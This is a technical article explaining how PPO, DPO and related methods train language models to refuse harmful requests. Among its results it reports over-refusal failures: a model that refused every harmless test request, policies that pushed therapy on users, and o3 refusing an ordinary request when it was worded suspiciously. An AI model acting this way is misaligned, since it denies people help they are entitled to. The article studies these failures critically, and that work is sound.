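# Proximal Policy Optimisation and Direct Preference Optimisation in language model safety training

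## Safety training and the objective PPO and DPO share

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) are two methods for changing the behaviour of a language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Both use judgements of the model's answers, usually that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers use them for many purposes, such as improving summaries or keeping answers to a requested length. In safety training, the aim is for the model to decline harmful requests or redirect them safely, and still answer harmless ones. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. DPO leaves out the scoring and adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers. Although the procedures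 differ, they start from the same mathematical goal.

### What safety training changes

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. This training does not treat harmful text as worse than harmless text, so a model that has seen dangerous instructions can reproduce them when a prompt makes them likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

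Training a model to follow instructions does not by itself make it safe, so safety needs its own training signal. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and gave priority to helpfulness during training. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but much more toxic output when the prompt asked for toxic text. In most cases, it also followed instructions that could cause harm.

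Researchers treat the model being trained as a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a harmful request, a policy might put 10% of its probability on refusals and 90% on answers that comply. Safety training shifts probability from the compliant answers to the refusals, ideally with little change to the policy on other prompts.

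Safety training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, including good refusals. SFT doesn't show the model what makes one answer worse than another, so developers follow it with training on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked better.

Most of the design of safety training lies in deciding which answer in a pair counts as better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built their pairs from SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. This puts safety first while still training the model to be helpful. When both answers are harmful, the preferred one may only be the less harmful of the two.

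### Judges and measures

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so much of it is now done by a *judge*, a model that labels, scores or compares answers during training or testing. The judge's instructions need to suit the kind of prompt. *DACE* (2026), which trains models against adversarial prompts, gives its training judge separate instructions for harmless prompts, so that it assesses helpfulness and counts a refusal as a fault. Without these instructions, the training would have rewarded the model for refusing harmless prompts.

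Three measures recur in the literature. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial prompts, written to get round a model's safety training, that draw a harmful answer. The *safety rate* is the share of answers to test prompts that an evaluator counts as safe. *Over-refusal* is declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% and a safety rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without a figure for over-refusal.

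The results also depend on how the answers are judged. For its hardest tests, *DACE* used GPT-4o to score each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). Converting such scores to a single attack success rate requires deciding whether a 3 counts as a success. Two papers that use different cutoffs can report different rates for identical answers, so comparisons across papers are less reliable than comparisons within one.

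A count of refusals can also hide a poor result. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used SFT and then DPO to make a model safer in Hausa, a West African language. After DPO, the model refused every harmful prompt in the test and its false refusal rate fell to 11%, but 94–95% of the refusals were of low linguistic quality. The researchers attribute this to DPO rewarding an answer for being better than the one it is paired with, which gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

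Preference training does not make a model safer by default. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on safety-related text and one that finished on ordinary web text. Both went through the same SFT, then the same DPO with preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Between the SFT and DPO stages, refusal of harmful prompts fell less in the version trained on safety text. DPO's effect on safety depends on the preference pairs, and pairs chosen for general quality can undo some of the safety behaviour learned in SFT.

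### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair records only which answer won. To optimise anything, both methods need to connect that verdict to a number, the *reward* r(x, y), which stands for how good answer y is as a reply to prompt x. The connection they use is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

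*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compared predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and a refusal that points to a safe alternative has a reward of 2 while a compliant answer has a reward of 1. The formula gives a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%, that a labeller prefers the refusal. A reward gap of 2 would raise this to 88%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

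Only the gap between two rewards affects the predicted preference. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so a reward has no natural zero and no level at which an answer counts as "safe". It only ranks answers to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone.

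Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' known choices probable under the formula. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the refusal and 1.31 if the labeller chose the compliant answer. PPO normally fits a separate *reward model* with this loss before reinforcement learning begins. DPO applies the same loss to the policy, using the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores.

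Human raters are noisier than the Bradley–Terry formula allows for. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in score between two answers grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that raters have some constant rate of error however obvious the choice, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. This seems more realistic for safety labels, since a tired labeller can click the wrong button even when an answer is flagrantly harmful.

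### The objective

With rewards in hand, the goal of both methods fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy π gives to prompts x from a training set D. The second term, the *KL penalty*, penalises the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the reference model gives it. The constant beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty.

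When the reward concerns safety, the first term pushes probability towards refusals on harmful prompts. The KL penalty discourages changes to the policy unless they raise the reward enough to outweigh it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-reward answer. An example of such collapse would be a model that gave the same stock apology to every prompt containing an alarming word.

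The penalty has a cost for safety as well, because the reference model is the one that needs fixing. Take the policy that refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time, and let a refusal earn a reward of 2 and a compliant answer 0. With β at 1, a policy that stays put earns 0.2 on average and pays nothing. One that always refuses earns 2 but pays 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so it ends up worse off than if it had not changed at all. The best policy lies in between, and the objective has an exact solution that locates it:

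$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In this example, the resulting policy refuses about 45% of the time. Halving β to 0.5 raises that to 86%, and at 0.1 the policy refuses practically always. Even a perfectly optimised policy can therefore be unsafe if the reward gap is small compared with β. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. This is one reason to teach refusals during SFT, before either method starts.

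The objective averages over the prompts in D, so the choice of prompts affects over-refusal. If every training prompt were harmful, nothing in the first term would count against refusing everything, and the penalty would measure drift only on those prompts. The obvious remedy is to mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them. How much this matters seems to vary with the method. The training recipe in *CHASE* (2026) needed no harmless prompts during its reinforcement learning stage, but the paper describes them as critical in the SFT stage that followed, where they made up a third of the data.

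In the objective, the answers y come from the policy being trained. PPO is *on-policy* because it repeatedly samples answers from the current model, scores them and updates the model. Standard DPO is *off-policy* because it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which may come from an earlier version of the model or from a different model. Both methods have the same ideal policy, but the fixed pairs may never include the harmful answers that the current model would actually give. *Online DPO* is a compromise that samples new pairs from the model during training and has a judge or reward model label them. When this happens in separate rounds, it is usually called *iterative DPO*.

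PPO and DPO were both conceived around the shared objective, but some current training runs depart from it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes dropping the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage. The report calls this common practice and says the change caused neither instability nor over-optimisation, in which a model keeps gaining reward after the reward has stopped tracking quality. The training drew on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. The finding may not carry over to safety training, where the judge is a learned model with blind spots.

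### How the methods developed

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that a system could learn a reward from people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They used that reward to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with older reinforcement learning algorithms. A month later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and also tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling and several small updates, with a clip that removes the incentive for large ones. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues combined learned rewards with PPO at scale to train InstructGPT. They began with SFT, fitted a reward model to human rankings, and then used PPO. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

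Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in 2023 to pursue the same objective as PPO without reinforcement learning, and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the critic, an extra network that predicts future reward, with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. They built it for mathematics, and it was later used in safety training.

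Recent technical reports mostly combine these methods. The published Olmo 3 recipe uses SFT, DPO and GRPO, and *WildTrace* (2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter version in that order. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trained its instruction-following models with SFT and then online DPO, which it found significantly better than offline DPO at matching human preferences. Its reasoning models had a GRPO stage between the two, first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning and then on general tasks. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes an online DPO stage. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained with SFT and then ordinary DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, which targeted safety, writing and instruction following. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4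 uses a newer technique, on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities on answers the student wrote.

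## How PPO is used to train a model to be safe

PPO pursues the shared objective by having the model generate responses, scoring them, and updating the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Only the prompts and the reward make this training specific to safety, so most published work on PPO safety training is about how to build the reward.

### The training loop

A typical run goes through these steps:

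1. Fit a reward model to preference pairs, then freeze it.
2. Have the policy answer a batch of prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model.
4. Estimate the advantage of each token, using the critic.
5. Take several small, clipped gradient steps on the batch, and train the critic on the same batch.
6. Discard the batch and return to step 2.

The reward model usually starts as a language model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, took a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model, the same size as their policy, and replaced the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then lowers the Bradley–Terry loss:

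$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their rewards into a probability. The first reward model that Dai and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on 78% of held-out pairs, so it misranked roughly one pair in five before PPO began searching for high-scoring answers.

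The reward model scores only the finished answer, so PPO needs a way to work out which tokens earned the score. The critic supplies this by predicting, at every point in the answer, the reward still to come. Schulman and colleagues compare one prediction with the next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In this formula s_t is the prompt plus the answer so far, V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at that point, r_t is any reward paid at that token, and γ is a discount on later reward. A positive δ_t means that the token left the answer in a better position than the critic expected. The advantage adds up these surprises from the token onwards, and gives less weight to the later ones through a constant c between 0 and 1:

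$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + c\,\delta_{t+1} + c^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 because the model usually complies. This time the model's first token happens to begin a refusal, and the critic's prediction rises to 2.0. With γ = 1 and no reward given yet, the surprise at that token is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the rest of the answer goes as predicted, the later surprises are all zero and the token's advantage is +1.5.

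### The clipped update

The obvious next move is to raise the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. However, the advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, and they become less accurate as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues found that taking many steps on the same batch often led to destructively large updates, so PPO maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

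The ratio ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip range ε is often 0.2, so the clipped term treats any ratio above 1.2 as 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 as 0.8.

If the refusal token has an advantage of +1.5 and the steps so far have raised its probability from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. The objective takes the smaller one, 1.8. Raising the token's probability further would not change this value, so the gradient is zero and this term no longer pushes the probability up.

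A token with an advantage of −1.5, such as the first word of a compliant answer, might also have a ratio of 1.5. This can happen because all tokens share the same network weights, so a step that helps one token can move another the wrong way. The unclipped product is −2.25 and the clipped product is −1.8. PPO uses the smaller one, −2.25, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back down.

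The two cases differ because the refusal token's probability has moved in the right direction and the compliant token's in the wrong one. Moving the refusal token's probability further would rely on an estimate that is already out of date, so its gradient is zero. The compliant token keeps its gradient so that training can correct the mistake. If the compliant token's ratio had instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped product would be −1.05 and the clipped one −1.2. The objective would take the clipped value, and the gradient would again be zero. The clip therefore removes the incentive to move a probability too far in the right direction, but it never prevents a correction.

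Clipping makes safety training gradual. If each batch raised a token's probability exactly to the clip limit, 1.2 times its old value, a refusal that started at 1% would need about 25 batches to approach certainty. Updates for other tokens can still push the probability past the limit. In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each method on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39.

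### The KL penalty

Small steps can still add up to a large drift from the reference model, so the KL penalty lowers the reward according to the total drift. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is beta times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the reward model gives a score of 2.0, beta is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 8, the answer's net reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.2. A log-ratio of 8 means that the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as the reference model to write this answer. A 40-token answer reaches that ratio if each token is about 22% more likely. An answer with a score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 0 would have a higher net reward.

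In practice, developers subtract the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token, as Dai and colleagues did with beta set to 0.1. The value of beta varies widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from Anthropic. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and they suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

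Dai and colleagues also ran their whole pipeline three times, and from the second run onwards they used the policy from the previous run as the reference model. This lets a model that starts out unsafe move further from its original behaviour. In the earlier example, a policy that refused 10% of the time could rise only to about 45% with beta at 1. If the improved policy becomes the reference for a second run, the optimum rises to 86%, and a third run takes it to 98%. In this idealised case, three runs with a moving reference allow as much drift as one run with beta cut to a third.

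### One score for helpfulness and harmlessness

The simplest way to put safety into the reward is to train one reward model on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected these judgements in separate tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which was then labelled as the rejected one. This second set contained about 42,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained a single preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) on both sets, then used PPO to maximise its score minus the small KL penalty. PPO training used 137,000 prompts from the collected data and 369,000 written by a language model.

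The two kinds of judgement conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Training on both kinds of data worked, and worked better in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the model with 52 billion. Crowdworkers judged that, after PPO, the models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone, and still very helpful.

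The weakness of this design is that a single score doesn't show why an answer did well. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data, in which crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful answer. From these comparisons the model learned what to avoid, but very little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, and "I can't answer that" already scored near the top. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO partly fixed the problem.

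### Comparisons that a model makes from written principles

Anthropic's next method addressed both the evasive answers and the cost of human labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with judgements from a language model, guided by about ten written principles. They admitted to choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. The method has two stages:

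- In the supervised stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers prompts that invite harmful replies. The researchers then ask it to criticise its own answer in the light of one of the principles and to rewrite it, and they can repeat this with other principles. The final rewrites become the training examples for SFT.
- In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model reads a principle and chooses the better answer, as in a multiple-choice question. The researchers add these choices to human comparisons on helpfulness, train a preference model on the mixture, and use its score as the reward.

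The formula for the reward is therefore the same as before, and only the origin of the harmlessness labels has changed.

To check whether a model could do the labelling, the researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers with a known better choice. Language models that reasoned step by step before choosing were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the gap narrowed with larger models. In the final comparison, crowdworkers judged the new models, which were trained without human labels for harm, less harmful than the human-feedback models at the same level of helpfulness. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless, so part of the difference comes from a change in what counted as a good answer.

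### A separate cost with a limit

With either kind of label, a single score lets an answer make up for harm by being more helpful. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, separated the two. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a *cost model* C, in which a higher number means a more harmful answer:

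$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l)) + \log \sigma(s_w\, C(y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, C(y_l))\big]$$

Here y_w is the more harmful of the two answers, and the label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which makes a limit on the cost meaningful. An ordinary reward has no such zero point.

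PPO then has a constrained problem to solve. It should make the average reward as high as possible, and keep the average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and training raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under:

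$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

In the last of the three runs, the limit on the average cost was −3 (so d was 3), λ started at 1 and its learning rate α was 0.04. If the average cost were −1, the bracket would be 2 and λ would rise to about 1.08. If the average cost were −4, the bracket would be −1 and λ would fall to about 0.96. The penalty for harm therefore grows while the model is too harmful, and helpfulness gets more weight again once the model is safe enough.

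Over the three runs, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, had little safety training, and the test prompts came partly from the team's own attempts to break its models. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the answers. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they labelled the two separately, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

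The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to meet it, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. With a limit of 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +9, which may be why they tightened the limit to −3 after the first run. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods have replaced the average with stricter conditions, such as a statistical guarantee that the limit holds with high confidence.

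A later test also casts doubt on how well Safe RLHF transfers. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. Niu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Safe RLHF with equal care. But the increase is plausible, since a reward for helpfulness can erode refusals the model has already learned if the cost model is weaker than the model's existing training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *BSO* that each stage of the pipeline (reward model, cost model, reinforcement learning and multiplier updates) adds its own instabilities and requires more computation.

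### Rules as part of the reward

All three designs so far train a scoring model on judgements, and some of the instructions can be lost in the process. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples from OpenAI. Some labellers who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The first PPO run on human safety data produced a model that refused every harmless request in the test set, because the comparisons contained too few examples in which refusing a harmless request ranked low.

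Their alternative breaks the policy down into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. An ideal reply to a seriously harmful request apologises briefly and declines without a lecture. An ideal reply to a harmless one complies. The total reward adds the graded features to the score of a reward model that has seen only helpfulness data:

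$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi_i$$

Each φ_i is a feature, usually the probability that one statement is true, and each w_i is its weight. There are only about 20 features for each type of reply, so fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The fitting data consists of answers that a model wrote to order, four for each prompt, whose correct ranking follows from the rules. For each pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the loss is

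$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a compliant answer to a harmful request and 0.5 to a good refusal. The loss is then 2.5. If the rules add 2 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the compliant answer, the totals become 2.5 and 1.0, so the refusal leads by 1.5 and the loss is zero.

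The only human labels this needed for safety were on 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. They then compared three versions of a large model, all trained with PPO:

| Reward used in PPO | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data plus human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
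| Helpfulness data plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score gives the two percentages equal weight. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human safety data. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, that model avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time, against 96.0% for the model trained with rules. The human evaluation was small, with only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal, and the evaluators were researchers on the team.

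The method depends on a strong grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next largest. Training with smaller graders made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Safe completions

OpenAI later changed what it rewards. Under the rules above, as in most refusal training, the correct type of reply depends on the request, which causes problems when the user's purpose is unclear. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). It answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Safe-completion training bases the reward on the answer rather than the request. A model may give general information on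 a sensitive subject as long as the answer would not make harm materially easier.

In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The examples include reasoning that consults the written safety policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how well each answer complies with the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. The reward is the product of the two scores:

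$$r = h \cdot s$$

For a dangerous request, an answer with every detail might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, while a refusal with good alternatives might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a definite violation, as it could when they were added. However, a curt refusal with no helpful content also earns close to 0, so in principle the reward does little to favour refusing over complying when the policy can't find a useful safe reply. The design relies on a good safe alternative almost always being available, and the SFT stage teaches the model to look for one.

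Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one using refusal training and the other safe completions. They then graded both versions' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, about as safe as the other on benign and malicious prompts, and more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They judged its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other version's in 30%. The safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers argue that the extra failures were mostly minor.

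OpenAI also compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, including overall ability, so the controlled experiment, which showed a smaller effect, is better evidence of what the training method does.

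### Training without a critic

Every method above needs only one number for each answer, and a developer can use that number to update the model without a critic. Leaving out the critic avoids its errors and the need to train a second large network. Two critic-free variants are common in safety work, and both keep PPO's clipped update.

If a group of G answers to one prompt has rewards r_1 to r_G, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

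$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the average of the group's rewards and σ_r is their standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. In the version that Niu and colleagues describe, the KL penalty goes straight into the loss and not into the reward.

Suppose the policy gives four answers to a harmful prompt. Three are refusals with a reward of 1, and one complies and gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.58 and the compliant answer has −1.73. If all four answers refuse, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all four comply, so the model can't learn a refusal through GRPO if the policy never samples one.

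Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. Niu and colleagues count this as a strength because it keeps the training signal strong when rewards rarely differ. With a learned judge it is also a risk, since a meaningless difference of 0.01 in the scores moves the policy as much as a clear difference between a safe answer and a harmful one.

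REINFORCE++ builds on REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that raises the probability of an action in proportion to the reward that followed. It adds PPO's clip and token-by-token KL penalty, and it normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, as GRPO does. Suppose a batch contains four refusals to one harmful prompt, each with a reward of 1, and four compliant answers to another, each with a reward of 0. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. REINFORCE++ gives the refusals +1 and the compliant answers −1, so it can make a harmful answer less likely even when every sampled answer to that prompt is harmful. The drawback is that it compares answers to different prompts, so it can't distinguish a prompt on which every possible answer scores low from one the model handles badly. Self-RedTeam and other experiments that train an attacker and a defender together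 use PPO-style methods like these.

Niu and colleagues built a safety method on GRPO but removed the KL penalty, because it pulls the policy back towards a less safe reference model. Instead, they record the model's internal activations on general tasks such as mathematics and coding before training, then remove from each safety update any component that would change how the model processes those activations. They report better results than earlier methods on seven safety benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven benchmarks of general ability, using 40% of the safety data in a public dataset.

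### What developers disclose

Early papers from the large developers were quite open about the algorithm. Bai, Jones and colleagues named PPO and reported the strength of the KL penalty and the number of prompts. Mu and colleagues also named PPO and reported the balance of harmful and harmless prompts, though they described model sizes only relative to one another and to GPT-4. In 2024 Xu and colleagues could still write that PPO had produced both ChatGPT and Claude.

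Later accounts describe the reward in more detail than the optimiser. Yuan and colleagues explain how they compute the reward and build the SFT examples, and how the safety policy changed. Their method section refers only to "reinforcement learning" and does not specify the algorithm, the clip range or the strength of any KL penalty. They describe Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) as reporting a preference for answers that comply with policy and are also more helpful, which again concerns the training signal. Developers of open models, such as Olmo 3 and Ministral 3, do name their algorithms.

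This does not establish whether OpenAI used a critic in safe-completion training. The reward h · s would work equally well with PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE++, and a developer could also use it to rank pairs of answers for DPO.

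## What makes PPO safety training unstable

PPO safety training goes wrong in two ways. In some runs, the updates are too noisy or too weak for training to converge, and the model ends up little better than it started, or worse. In others, training converges smoothly on behaviour that earns a high reward but that the developer never wanted, such as refusing almost everything. Better tuning of the optimiser can fix the first problem but does little for the second, which usually needs a different reward or different prompts.

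### Noise in the updates

The critic is meant to show which tokens earned the reward, but it often does this badly. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They had the model continue partial answers many times and used the share of successful continuations as each partial answer's true value. The true value often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

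Part of the cause is the critic's loss. The reward arrives only at the end, so training uses the same final reward R as the target at every token. If the critic's predictions for an answer of T tokens are v_1 to v_T, with mean v̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. In the earlier example of a refusal that earns 2.0, the correct predictions were 0.5 before the first token and 2.0 after it. These predictions have a loss of 1.13 over the two points. Predicting 1.25 at both points gives half that loss, although both predictions are wrong.

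If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout and the constant c is 1, every token in the refusal gets an advantage of +1.5. An accurate critic would give that credit to the first token alone. With the inaccurate critic, PPO trains a second network but gets roughly the same signal that GRPO gets without a critic.

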